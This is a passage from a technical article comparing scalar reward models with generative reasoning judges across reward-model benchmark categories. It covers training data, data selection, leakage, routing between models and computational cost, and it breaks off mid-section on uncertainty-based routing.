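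One Factuality prompt is a request for the differences between Test cricket and one-day cricket. A Test side bats at most twice, but one wrong answer gives both sides at least four innings. Another includes a made-up "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes. These errors appear deep inside long answers that are otherwise sound.

A reasoning judge can notice that the answers disagree about the number of innings, but it needs to know something about cricket to tell which is right. If it remembers that a Test match has at most four innings in total, it can work out that each side gets two. If it remembers nothing relevant, it is still guessing, even if it reasons for longer.

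JudgeBench's Knowledge category shows how little extra reasoning can add. Going from low to high effort raised o3-mini's score by only 4.5 points here, far less than on logic puzzles or code. Liu and colleagues report these scores for the category's 154 pairs:

| Model | Kind | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 76.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | scalar | 70.1 |
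| o3-mini, high effort | prompted, reasons by default | 67.5 |
| o1-preview | prompted, reasons by default | 66.2 |
| o3-mini, low effort | prompted, reasons by default | 63.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | scalar | 62.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | prompted, reasons by default | 59.1 |
| GPT-4o | prompted judge | 50.6 |

Liu and colleagues describe Skywork's lead over o3-mini as significant, but at 9.1 points it is slightly less than the unpaired margin of 10. The judges also had to choose correctly with the answers in both orders. As in JudgeBench's Math category, a scalar model with 0.6 billion parameters beats DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that some of the scalar models' success comes from cues in the writing.

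By contrast, J1-Llama-70B leads DeepSeek's scalar model by 10 points on PPE's MMLU-Pro questions, which come from the same source. Many MMLU-Pro questions in physics or economics need a calculation as well as a fact, and a generative judge can do the calculation. DeepSeek's scalar model is also weaker than Skywork's newer ones.

Knowledge does matter for scalar models. Across Skywork's Qwen3 models, which were trained on the same preference pairs, Factuality scores rise from 58.2% at 0.6 billion parameters to 79.8% at 8 billion. The same increase in size adds only about 9 points on precise instructions. Larger models store more facts, which helps with questions about cricket but not with counting emojis. Training the same starting model on a different set of preference pairs can also raise or lower its Factuality score by more than 10 points.

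Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model scores 9.1 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Factuality, nearly twice the margin of error. Factual knowledge can't explain this lead, because Gemini almost certainly has more of it.

Part of the reason may be that more than half of the material involves planted errors. Malik and colleagues found that reward models catch these more easily than natural errors. A scalar model may detect an invented claim from the way it is worded, even if it has not learned the correct fact.

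Judges may also choose an answer despite being able to detect its errors. While building the category, Malik and colleagues prompted Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pick the most accurate of the four answers. They kept an item only if its choice matched GPT-4o's labels, so it had chosen correctly on every remaining item. Yet it scored 73.3% when it judged these items for the benchmark. Chance can explain some of the drop, because a second attempt would not repeat every lucky choice. The rest presumably arises because, when a judge has to pick the best answer, a clear layout or extra detail can outweigh an error that it would have caught if asked only about accuracy.

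Search could supply a fact that the judge lacks, and the best evidence for this comes from human labelling. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of labelling preference pairs and trained a scalar model on each set of labels. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had notes on what a good answer needed, and 3.2 points when they had search engines and strong language models as well. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of search from that of the other tools, and the average covers far more than factual accuracy.

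Searching during labelling costs money once, whereas a judge that searches adds a cost to every comparison. But a scalar model can't look anything up afterwards, and only a system that can retrieve the scorecard has a chance of checking an answer about last week's match.

The Factuality score is useful for best-of-N. In the best-of-16 tests by Malik and colleagues, it correlated more strongly with the average result than any other category score did. The correlations were weaker for IFEval and for PopQA, a test of little-known facts, so a good score is a less certain guide for those uses.

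### Several right answers

Most categories ask only whether the right answer beats the wrong ones. Ties also asks whether a reward model treats equally right answers about equally. Take a prompt that asks for a colour of the rainbow, with three right answers and a wrong one:

| Reward model | Red | Green | Blue | Brown (wrong) | Lowest right minus highest wrong | Spread of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
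| A | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 5.0 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 5.0 | 3.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 4.2 |

A and B put every right answer above brown, so both pass the first part of the test. C fails it because blue scores below brown. The second part compares the last two columns. Write $R$ for the scores of the right answers and $W$ for those of the wrong ones. A model passes if

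$$\min R - \max W > \max R - \min R$$

A passes because 1.5 is more than 0.5, and B fails. The Ties score is a weighted combination of the two parts. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten would change neither result, so the rule works for scalar models with different ranges.

B's scores would cause problems in training. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, they imply a 92% chance that red beats blue but only an 82% chance that blue beats brown. An assistant would gain more reward by switching from blue to red than from brown to blue, and could end up answering "red" every time.

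The two LMUnit models have the highest Ties scores, but the category has only 102 items, so the scalar 70-billion-parameter Llama model, at 88.3%, is effectively level with them. Smaller scalar models can also do well. Malik and colleagues' model, built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored 87.6% after training on two preference collections together. The best versions trained on each collection alone scored 62.4% and 56.0%.

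Coarse ratings, which hurt judges elsewhere, should help here. A judge that gives every right colour 10 out of 10 and every wrong one 1 passes both parts, but it fails if it also gives 10 to a single wrong answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 67.2% is far below this ideal. A judge that only names a favourite gives no ratings from which to measure a spread.

### How LMUnit scores an answer

LMUnit reads a prompt, an answer and a question about the answer, such as "Does the response directly address the prompt's query or topic?" Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues (2024), in *LMUnit*, call such a question a unit test, after the small checks that programmers write for their code. The model assigns a probability to each whole-number score from 0 to 6, and the final score is the average weighted by those probabilities:

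$$\hat{y} = \sum_{k=0}^{6} k \cdot P(k)$$

Suppose LMUnit gives one answer an 80% chance of a 5 and a 20% chance of a 4, and another answer a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4. If the model printed only its most likely score, both answers would get a 5. Weighting each score by its probability gives 4.8 and 4.6, so the first answer ranks higher. On the original RewardBench, the Llama-based LMUnit scored 91.6% with weighted scores and 70.2% with printed ones.

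Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained LMUnit with three losses at once. One teaches it to reproduce written explanations and scores, another penalises the distance between its scores and known ratings, and the third works much like the Bradley-Terry loss on preference pairs. For tied pairs, however, the third loss is the squared difference between the two scores, which pushes them together. The usual Bradley-Terry loss has no such term because every pair has a winner. The tie term may have helped LMUnit on Ties, though the paper's comparison of losses doesn't cover that benchmark. The scalar Llama model did nearly as well without one, scoring 88.3%.

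LMUnit can also write an explanation before its score, but doing so lowered its RewardBench accuracy from 91.6% to 83.8%. Further training on good and bad explanations brought it back only to 85.4%. In its best configuration it writes almost nothing, so its high scores on Factuality and Ties say little in favour of written reasoning. They do show the value of choosing the question. Its official RewardBench 2 scores use separate tests for each category, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 category-specific tests too:

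| Model | Instructions | Factuality | Precise Instruction Following | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | general tests | 82.5 | 45.6 | 86.7 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | tests for each category | 87.2 | 54.4 | 90.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | official benchmark prompt | 82.7 | 41.9 | 83.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | tests for each category | 84.2 | 47.9 | 91.7 |

When LMUnit and Claude are both given category-specific tests, none of the gaps between them exceeds the margin of error. A developer whose prompts all belong to one category can write such tests, but the developer of a general assistant would first have to sort the prompts by category.

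A test can also include facts. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues added a reference answer to each test question, the Llama-based LMUnit's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.67 to 0.70 on one benchmark and from 0.61 to 0.66 on another. This is an easy way to supply missing knowledge if someone already has a trustworthy answer.

### Rubrics for rules and facts

On RewardBench, LMUnit scored 91.0% when it used the same eight general tests for every prompt, and 81.8% when Saad-Falcon and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write eight new tests for each prompt.

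Yue and colleagues found that whether rubrics help depends on the category. In their experiments, a language model writes a rubric from the prompt alone, and a judge then applies it. The table compares these rubrics with their reusable guides, again on items not used to write the guides.

| Judge | Guidance | Factuality (375) | Precise Instruction Following (60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | 52.2 | 30.0 |
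| Qwen3-8B | rubric by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.5 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | guide | 64.3 | 42.8 |
| Rubric-ARM-8B | its own rubric | 51.8 | 57.3 |
| Rubric-ARM-8B | guide | 65.7 | 58.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | none | 69.1 | 45.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | its own rubric | 65.0 | 56.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | guide | 84.4 | 76.1 |

(Yue and colleagues print 89.89 for Rubric-ARM-8B with a guide on precise instructions, but the average they give for that row implies 58.89.)

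Yue and colleagues tested six combinations of a general-purpose judge and a generated rubric. All six raised the score on precise instructions, by 5 to 12 points, and lowered it on Factuality, by 2 to 9. A rubric written from the prompt can repeat the rule about emojis so that the judge checks for them, but it can't list in advance a false claim that appears only in one of the answers, such as the invented bonus for hitting sixes. When Yue and colleagues examined failed verdicts across RewardBench 2, the most common problem was a rubric that left out the criterion that mattered.

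The guides contain no answers to the test questions either, but they raised Factuality by 12 to 15 points for the two general-purpose judges in the table. This supports the suspicion that judges have more factual knowledge than their scores reflect but give accuracy too little weight. It could also mean that the guides capture patterns specific to this benchmark. Yue and colleagues' transfer tests help distinguish these explanations. A guide written from RM-Bench's Chat items, where the bad answers also contain factual errors, raised Qwen3-8B's Factuality score by about 7 points, more than half the gain from the benchmark's own guide. A guide written for Focus, where the bad answers miss the question, lowered the score by about 11 points.

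## Is it the type of model or its training?

Models on a leaderboard usually differ in other ways besides whether they write text. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter scalar model and Gemini 2.5 Pro have different sizes, starting models and training data, and any of these could explain why one leads on Focus and the other on Math. Two research groups have each published a matched comparison, which holds some of these factors fixed, with scores by category. Their results seem at first to contradict each other.

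### The same preferences for both kinds

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained one scalar model and one generative judge on each of four sets of human preferences. The sets were the full HelpSteer3-Preference (about 40,000 comparisons), its English part, its multilingual part, and the older HelpSteer2-Preference (about 9,000). The table gives their accuracy on RM-Bench, with the scalar model first in each cell and the judge second. The judges assessed each item once.

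| Training data | Chat | Math | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of HelpSteer3 | 73.6 / 73.7 | 82.7 / 91.4 | 66.1 / 75.0 | 91.4 / 90.6 |
| English part | 75.4 / 73.6 | 84.5 / 92.7 | 69.3 / 74.7 | 90.4 / 90.4 |
| Multilingual part | 86.2 / 77.2 | 82.4 / 91.9 | 66.8 / 74.7 | 94.1 / 92.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | 77.6 / 69.9 | 74.1 / 91.2 | 63.7 / 73.9 | 93.8 / 92.0 |

The judge leads in all four comparisons in both Math (by 8 to 17 points) and Code (by 5 to 10). In Safety, the two kinds of model are never more than 1.8 points apart. In Chat, the scalar model leads by 9.0 points with the multilingual data and by 7.7 with HelpSteer2, but the two are level with all the HelpSteer3 data. These results roughly fit the claim about checkable answers.

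The Math leads are well outside the margin of error. The Code leads are close to it, at about 8.5 points. The same result appeared with four training sets, so a lucky training run is unlikely to explain it, but all eight models answered the same 228 prompts, which may happen to suit the judges. The largest Chat gap is just inside its margin of error, which is wide because the category has only 129 prompts.

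On JudgeBench, the pattern holds mainly for programming. The judges lead in Coding with every training set, by 2 to 11 of the 42 pairs. In Math, the gap is at most 3 of 56 pairs, and in Knowledge, the scalar model is slightly ahead with three of the four training sets.

One serious weakness of the comparison is that the scalar models and the judges started from different models. The scalar models started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model. Wang and colleagues tried to train a judge from it too, without success, and switched to Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1, a related model that already reasoned at length.

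The judges' scores suggest that starting from Nemotron mattered a lot. Across the four training sets, their Math scores vary by only 1.5 points and their Code scores by 1.1, while the scalar models' scores vary by 10.4 and 5.6. If the judges had learned to check mathematics from the preferences, their Math scores would probably vary more between training sets. Nemotron probably had most of the ability already. A scalar model built on Nemotron would show how much of that ability remains when the model writes nothing.

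J1-Llama-70B started from the same Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the failed attempt, so that failure doesn't rule out turning an ordinary Llama model into a good judge. Liu and colleagues, who built Skywork's later models, list J1 at 82.7% overall on RM-Bench. NVIDIA's scalar models, trained from the same starting point on HelpSteer3 data, score between 78.5% and 82.4%. With the same starting model but different training data, J1's overall lead over the best of these scalar models narrows to 0.3 points.

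The two kinds of model also respond differently to mixed data. On JudgeBench, training on all of HelpSteer3 instead of the English part alone lowers the scalar model's score by 4.8 points and raises the judge's by 1.7. Wang and colleagues think a judge adapts better to the different standards in each part of the data, which is plausible because it can write different criteria for different prompts. However, their best judge on RM-Bench was trained only on the multilingual part.

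### DeepSeek's result runs the other way

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* compares a scalar model, DeepSeek-BTRM-27B, with a judge, DeepSeek-GRM-27B. Both start from Gemma-2-27B, a pretrained model from Google. They learned from the same preference data, except that the judge also learned from items with a single answer to rate.

In this comparison, the scalar model does better on answers a program can check, scoring 66.7% to 59.8% on PPE Correctness. It also does better on the human votes of PPE Preference, 68.3% to 64.7%. It does worse on RMB, 57.9% to 69.0%, and on RewardBench, 81.7% to 86.0% in the main results.

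The match isn't perfect, because the judge also trained on about 1.07 million general instruction examples and 186,000 sampled judgments. It needed the instruction examples because a pretrained model has only learned to continue text, not to carry out requests. After the first stage of training, the judge's average score was 68.8% with these examples and 63.3% without them.

The judge's critiques are short, which probably explains much of its weakness on PPE Correctness. For each prompt, it writes a few weighted criteria, critiques the answers and scores each one from 1 to 10. In one example, a student asks for a review of behavioural neuroscience that uses analogies or metaphors to explain it. The judge gives 30% of the weight to the depth of the metaphors, writes a few sentences about each answer and scores them 8 and 9. Unlike the scalar model, it picks the right answer.

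A judge can compare metaphors in a few sentences, but it needs more space to trace a program or solve a competition problem. The next table shows the scores on each PPE Correctness task. For the scores in the last column, the judge also received the correct answer.

| Task | Scalar model | Judge | Judge with the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 68.8 | 64.8 | 98.2 |
| MATH | 73.2 | 68.8 | 97.5 |
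| GPQA (science) | 56.8 | 55.6 | 99.8 |
| MBPP-Plus (code) | 68.8 | 50.1 | 86.6 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 66.0 | 59.8 | 75.9 |

More than half of the judge's deficit comes from code, where it scores 49.9% even with voting over 32 assessments, no better than guessing. On the three tasks with a short final answer, it makes almost no mistakes when it has the correct answer, so it can compare solutions but often can't solve the problem itself. The correct answer helps least on IFEval, which makes sense because one essay that obeys a rule about commas doesn't show whether another does.

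A judge that reasons for longer can supply the missing solution itself. DeepSeek-R1, which writes far more before its verdict, scored 95.6% in RewardBench's Reasoning category, against 83.8% for DeepSeek-GRM-27B. R1 is also a much larger model, and DeepSeek tested it on only 300 items across the whole benchmark. It scored lower than the smaller judge in Chat Hard and Safety.

NVIDIA's judges began as reasoning models and beat their scalar counterparts in mathematics and code, while DeepSeek's judge wrote short critiques and lost. This difference between the judges explains most of the conflict between the two sets of results. The term "generative judge" covers both kinds, so a result for one is weak evidence about the other.

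### A Safety score of 52.3%

DeepSeek's scalar model, DeepSeek-BTRM-27B, loses on RewardBench because of a single category, but the published tables leave some doubt about its exact score in that category. In the appendix, its four category scores average 87.1, but its listed total is 81.7. For DeepSeek-PairRM-27B, a second scalar model that reads both answers and outputs one number for the pair, the category scores average 81.7 and the listed total is 87.1.

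Someone evidently swapped either the two rows of category scores or the two totals. The main results repeat the same totals, so the rows are more likely to be the mistake. In that case, DeepSeek-BTRM-27B scored 52.3% in Safety. *RM-R1* copies the 52.3% and the 87.1% total under the other model's name. If the totals were swapped instead, DeepSeek-BTRM-27B scored 75.7% in Safety and 87.1% overall, slightly ahead of the judge's 86.0%.

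With either row, the scalar model beats the judge by about 8 points in Chat Hard and by 6 to 8 in Reasoning, but trails it by 12 or 36 in Safety. RMB shows the same split, without any doubt about the rows. On pairs of answers, the scalar model scores higher for helpfulness (83.0% to 80.5%) but much lower for harmlessness (51.0% to 76.1%).

Scalar models can do well on safety. Skywork's 2024 scalar model, which also comes from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, scores 91.9% in RewardBench Safety. Writing a critique before scoring doesn't prevent a low safety score. DeepSeek's semi-scalar model, trained on the same preferences, scored 56.2% even with eight critiques per answer.

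The starting model may be a better explanation. Wang and colleagues removed potentially unsafe prompts and answers from HelpSteer3, yet their scalar models score 90% or more on RM-Bench Safety. These models probably owe their ability to judge refusals to the earlier training of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, their starting model. DeepSeek's scalar models apparently had no such earlier training.

This can't be the whole explanation. Malik and colleagues trained a scalar model directly from the pretrained Llama 8B, and it still scored 82.7% on the Safety category of RewardBench 2, only 7 points less than one trained from the instruction-tuned version. Their preference data included the Skywork collection, which has several thousand safety pairs. DeepSeek also used that collection, but mixed it with other public sets and internal data. In that mix, pairs that reward helpfulness may have outweighed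 the safety pairs.

### Changing one ingredient at a time

Another way to separate the causes is to keep the type of model and change its training, as *RM-R1* does with a judge built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each row in the table adds something to the one above. The last row adds an initial training stage in which the judge imitates about 9,000 judgments written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3.

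| Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on verdicts | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 |
| + rubrics | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 |
| + sorting prompts into chat and reasoning | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 |
| + imitation of stronger models | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 |

The judge gains 8.8 points in Chat Hard and 8.9 in Reasoning from the first row to the last, so training adds about as many points on prompts without an answer key as on mathematics and code. It removes a larger share of the errors in Reasoning (65%) than in Safety (39%) or Chat Hard (34%). Reinforcement learning on verdicts accounts for about two-thirds of the rise in the average.

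A second experiment in *RM-R1* tests the effect of reasoning more directly by training two judges from the same Qwen model on the same preference pairs. One learned to output only the verdict, and the other learned to reason first. The verdict-only judge is still generative in form, but like a scalar model it has to decide without writing out any reasoning.

| Training on the full data | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
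|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 |
| Imitation of stronger models, then verdict only | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 |
| Imitation of stronger models, then reinforcement learning with reasoning | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |

Reasoning adds 0.5 points on RewardBench, 3.7 on RM-Bench and 7.1 on RMB. These gains are some of the best evidence against the claim that reasoning helps mainly where answers can be checked. If that were true, the largest gain should have been on RM-Bench, where more than half of the prompts are mathematics or code, rather than on RMB, which has no answer key.

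One objection is that the reasoning judge also learned the standards of Claude and o3, which may resemble those of GPT-4, the model that labelled RMB. The version in the middle row is partial evidence against this objection. It imitated the same judgments and then trained on verdicts alone, and it did no better on RMB than the version that was not trained on those judgments. Either the judge has to write out its reasoning to benefit from what it learned, or the later training overwrote it.

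When DeepSeek removed every pair based on the MATH dataset from its judge's training data, the judge's accuracy fell by only 1.3 points in RewardBench's Reasoning category but by 7.9 in Chat Hard. Training on problems with checkable answers can evidently improve a judge's accuracy on other kinds of prompts, so benchmark categories are a poor guide to which training data will help.

For scalar models, the best evidence comes from Malik and colleagues, who trained 120 of them with different starting models, data and settings. They used two collections of preferences. Skywork's has 80,000 pairs from existing datasets, and Tulu's has about 270,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4o. They trained five starting models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on each collection separately. The table shows how many points higher or lower the Skywork version scored on RewardBench 2 than the Tulu version, using the best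 run for each combination of starting model and collection.

| Category | Range over five starting models | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | +7.4 to +22.4 | +15.3 |
| Safety | +5.2 to +9.1 | +6.8 |
| Ties | −6.4 to +7.8 | +2.3 |
| Precise Instruction Following | −6.9 to +6.3 | +1.0 |
| Math | −5.5 to +7.1 | −0.2 |
| Factuality | −12.9 to −8.5 | −10.9 |

The means for Focus and Safety are nearly as large as the 17.9- and 8.6-point leads of Skywork's newer model over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scalar models tend to look strong in these two categories, and a change of training data alone can produce a difference of about that size between two scalar models. The reason is fairly clear for Safety, since the Skywork collection includes 6,709 pairs from WildGuard, a safety dataset, according to *RM-R1*.

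In Math, neither collection is consistently better, and Malik and colleagues conclude that the starting model matters overwhelmingly. Their model built on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 71.6% both with Skywork's data alone and with both collections together, while the other four small models scored between 57.9% and 66.7%. It also scored slightly higher than two scalar models with 70 billion parameters. But with the Tulu data alone, all five small models were within 3 points of each other, so a good starting model may need suitable data to show its advantage.

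These models output a score without writing anything, so at least some of a starting model's mathematical ability can carry over to scalar scoring. This is another reason to suspect that part of the Math lead of NVIDIA's judges comes from Nemotron.

### How Skywork selected 26 million pairs

Skywork's second-generation models are the main reason scalar models lead so many tables. They use the usual training objective but different data. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and selected 26 million of them in two stages.

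The first stage covered about a million pairs and went through eight rounds:

1. Human annotators checked some of the pairs, using search engines and language models where needed but making the final judgment themselves.
2. Language models labelled more pairs, and a scalar model trained on those labels.
3. The scalar model then took a test on the human-checked pairs. For each pair, the system looked for similar unlabelled ones, with more of them where the model had done badly.
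4. Language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-checked examples in the prompt, and the next round began.

The third step uses a simple rule. Let $p$ be the probability that the scalar model gives to the answer the humans preferred. The number of similar pairs to fetch is

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \leq 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

A wrong prediction adds eight new pairs. A correct prediction adds four when its confidence is low ($p = 0.6$) and one when it is high ($p = 0.9$). The training data therefore grow fastest around the model's mistakes.

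The second stage handled the remaining millions of pairs without human annotators. If the best scalar model so far agreed with a pair's existing label, the pair could stay unchanged. If not, language models judged the pair, again guided by human-checked examples. Another scalar model, trained only on human-checked pairs, filtered the data further.

The selection of pairs mattered more than their number. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unselected pairs did not improve on the model Liu and colleagues started with. In tests of a single round, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, and filtering by humans raised it by 2.3. Giving the language models similar human-checked examples raised the score by 0.9 points more than using them without examples.

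This makes the contrast between the two kinds of model less clear. Language models compared the answers in a large number of these pairs, under human guidance, and the scalar model learned from their judgments. In effect, generative judges did part of the judging once, before training, and the scalar model reuses it with a tiny fraction of the computation.

The data don't explain everything about Skywork's best model, though. Liu and colleagues trained seven of the eight models in the series on the 26 million pairs alone, with these average scores over seven benchmarks:

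| Llama-based model | Average | Qwen3-based model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 72.3 | 0.6B | 70.9 |
| – | – | 1.7B | 75.2 |
| 3B | 77.1 | 4B | 77.8 |
| 8B | 85.8 | 8B | 79.3 |

The smaller models of both families follow about the same curve, but Llama gains 8.7 points between 3 and 8 billion parameters, while Qwen gains 1.5 between 4 and 8 billion. Llama models are not better starting points in general, because the 3-billion-parameter one does not stand out. The data selection may have suited the 8-billion-parameter Llama in particular. Liu and colleagues used a preliminary version of that model in their data experiments, and data chosen around one model's mistakes may help that model most.

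### Leaked test items

Leakage, meaning that test questions or their labels were among the training pairs, is another possible cause of the jump. It could explain the difference between the models only if the Llama model memorised much more of what it saw, because any leaked items in the shared data were equally available to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, which shows no jump.

Newer benchmarks offer a rough test, because leakage should help less on previously unpublished questions. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 were new, and Malik and colleagues had not yet released the benchmark when Liu and colleagues ran their early experiments. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model leads INF-ORM, one of the strongest scalar models of 2024, by 13 to 19 points on RMB, RM-Bench and both parts of PPE, and by 7.6 points on RewardBench 2.

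Leakage would produce that drop, but some of it has other causes. INF-ORM is unusually good at Ties, a skill that no older benchmark tests, and without that category the lead is 10.2 points. On JudgeBench, which is older and public, the lead is only 9.8 points. Leakage may have inflated some of Skywork's scores, but a lead of about 10 points on mostly new prompts suggests that much of the improvement is real.

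Developers can also fit a benchmark without training on its items, by keeping whichever design choices raise the score. Malik and colleagues found signs of this with the original RewardBench. Scores on the old and new benchmarks agree closely for the models they trained themselves, but less closely for other developers' models. They suspect some developers optimised for the old benchmark.

Both problems affect leaderboards more than matched comparisons. If some of NVIDIA's preference pairs resemble benchmark items, the scalar model and the judge both learned from them. The two could still differ in what their starting models had been trained on earlier.

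### What is left for the type of model

A clean test would train a scalar model and a judge from the same reasoning model, on the same preferences, and report results for each by category. NVIDIA's experiment didn't start both from the same model, and DeepSeek's didn't include a judge that reasons at length.

For mathematics, it is still reasonable to credit part of the judges' lead to the reasoning they write out. Turning on thinking in small Qwen3 models, without changing their weights, raised their accuracy in RewardBench's Reasoning category by about 20 points. A scalar model has no equivalent step. But NVIDIA's gap of 8 to 17 points probably overstates the benefit, because a scalar model built on Nemotron would likely close some of it.

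The case is similar but weaker for code. Being generative is not enough to beat scalar models there. The judges that do so reason at length, and DeepSeek's judge shows that a short critique can give no benefit.

In Safety, there is no sign that the type of model matters by itself. NVIDIA's scalar model and generative judge, trained on the same preferences, score nearly the same. Other comparisons show large gaps, but these can favor either type, depending on the starting model and the number of safety pairs in the training data. The data is therefore the first place to look when either type needs to follow a particular safety policy.

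Chat is the hardest category to settle. NVIDIA's scalar model leads by 9 points when trained on one set of preferences but has no lead when trained on another, and much of its best score comes from not being misled by response length. But RM-R1 gained most from reasoning on RMB, which consists of ordinary and harmful user requests. For these prompts, the preferences a model was trained on predict its score better than whether it writes out its reasoning before deciding.

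## Choosing one kind, or combining them

Because training matters at least as much as type, a developer should compare two particular models on the prompts they will actually face. A small test can settle most of the choice:

1. Take a few hundred real prompts, sort them into kinds such as mathematics, code, sensitive requests and open chat, and note the share of each.
2. For each kind, collect pairs of answers from the assistant that the reward model will score. Another assistant's mistakes may be easier or harder to detect.
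3. Run both reward models on every pair, and run the judge in both orders.
4. Ask people which answer is better wherever the two models disagree or the judge's verdict changes with the order.
5. Multiply the gap between the models on each kind by that kind's share, and add up the results.
6. Weigh the total against the extra cost of the judge.

Step 4 needs few labels because pairs the models agree on add the same amount to both scores. If the models disagree on 100 of 500 pairs, people need to label only those 100, and the margin of error on the gap between the scores is about 4 points.

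Published scores can stand in for such a test at first. On RewardBench 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads Skywork's 8-billion-parameter scalar model by 12.2 points on Math and trails it by 17.9 on Focus. Suppose an assistant gets only mathematics and general chat, with Focus representing chat. If $m$ is the share of mathematics, the judge is the better choice when

$$12.2\,m > 17.9\,(1-m), \quad\text{or}\quad m > \frac{17.9}{30.1} \approx 0.59$$

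A tutoring service whose prompts are 80% mathematics should therefore pick Gemini, and a general assistant with 10% should pick Skywork's model. The choice is less certain between those extremes, because the Math gap has a margin of 7.5 points, which could put the threshold anywhere from 48% to 79%. The threshold also depends on using Focus to stand in for chat. If users mostly complain about false statements, Factuality is a better stand-in, and the threshold drops to 43%.

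The calculation also assumes that the developer's prompts are about as hard as the benchmark's, that the task is to find one good answer among four, and that every wrong choice does equal harm. The last assumption often fails for safety prompts. A developer who considers a mistake on a dangerous request five times as bad as one on an algebra problem can multiply the share of dangerous requests by five before adding up.

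### Sending each category to the better model

A developer can also use both models, with a classifier, called a router, to send each prompt to one of them. The table assumes equal shares of Math, Safety and Focus prompts.

| Method | Math | Safety | Focus | Average | Prompts sent to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork's model for everything | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 90.9 | 0% |
| Gemini for everything | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 86.1 | 100% |
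| Perfect routing | 89.8 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 95.0 | 33% |
| Routing with 10% errors | 88.6 | 95.8 | 96.6 | 93.7 | 37% |

The last row assumes that the router misroutes prompts equally often in all three categories, and that misrouted prompts are no harder than the rest. With this mix, routing beats Skywork's model alone as long as the router misroutes less than about 32% of prompts.

Routing helps much less when mathematics is rare. If mathematics makes up 10% of prompts and the other two categories 45% each, perfect routing gains only 1.2 points over Skywork's model, and a router that misdirects 10% of prompts does slightly worse than Skywork's model alone. Most of its mistakes send chat and safety prompts to the judge, which is weaker in those categories. Leaving a mathematics prompt with the scalar model just misses a possible gain, so the router should send a prompt to the judge only when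 it is clearly mathematical.

The same model must score all answers to one prompt, since raw scores from different reward models aren't comparable. Reinforcement learning has the same problem when different models score different prompts, but some algorithms avoid it by rescaling the rewards within each group of answers to one prompt.

### The price of a judgment

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA estimate that one generative judgment takes over 100 times as much computation as one scalar score. At that ratio, sending even 1% of the work to the judge roughly doubles the total computation, and perfect routing in the example above would take about 34 times as much as the scalar model alone.

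On Math, Gemini chooses correctly on about 12 more prompts in every 100, so the developer pays for about eight judged prompts per additional correct choice, or about 33 ratings if the judge rates each of the four answers separately. That may be affordable for someone filtering a dataset once but too expensive for a free chat service that generates sixteen answers to every question.

Reinforcement learning requires the most judgments, because the reward model scores every answer that the assistant writes during training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used 32 GPUs to train an assistant and another 32 to run the reasoning judge, for about 120 hours. Their judge rated answers one at a time. Comparing answers in pairs took roughly six times as long on the same hardware, because eight answers to a prompt need eight ratings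 but form 28 pairs.

### Asking the judge only when in doubt

Routing by category sends even easy arithmetic to the compute-heavy generative judge and leaves even hard chat prompts with the scalar model. Several systems instead get a fast verdict on every item and use reasoning only when that verdict looks doubtful.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, combined DeepSeek-R1 with a small, fast model that reads both answers together and outputs one number for the pair. They avoided the usual scalar model, which scores each answer separately, because only the differences between its scores have meaning, so variation in a single score is a poor measure of uncertainty.

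Their system distinguishes two reasons for doubt. Two answers may be so similar in quality that people would disagree about them, in which case a second opinion adds little. Or the pair may be unlike anything in the training data, and then a stronger judge can help. The system measures only the second:

$$p = \frac{g}{u}, \qquad u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}$$

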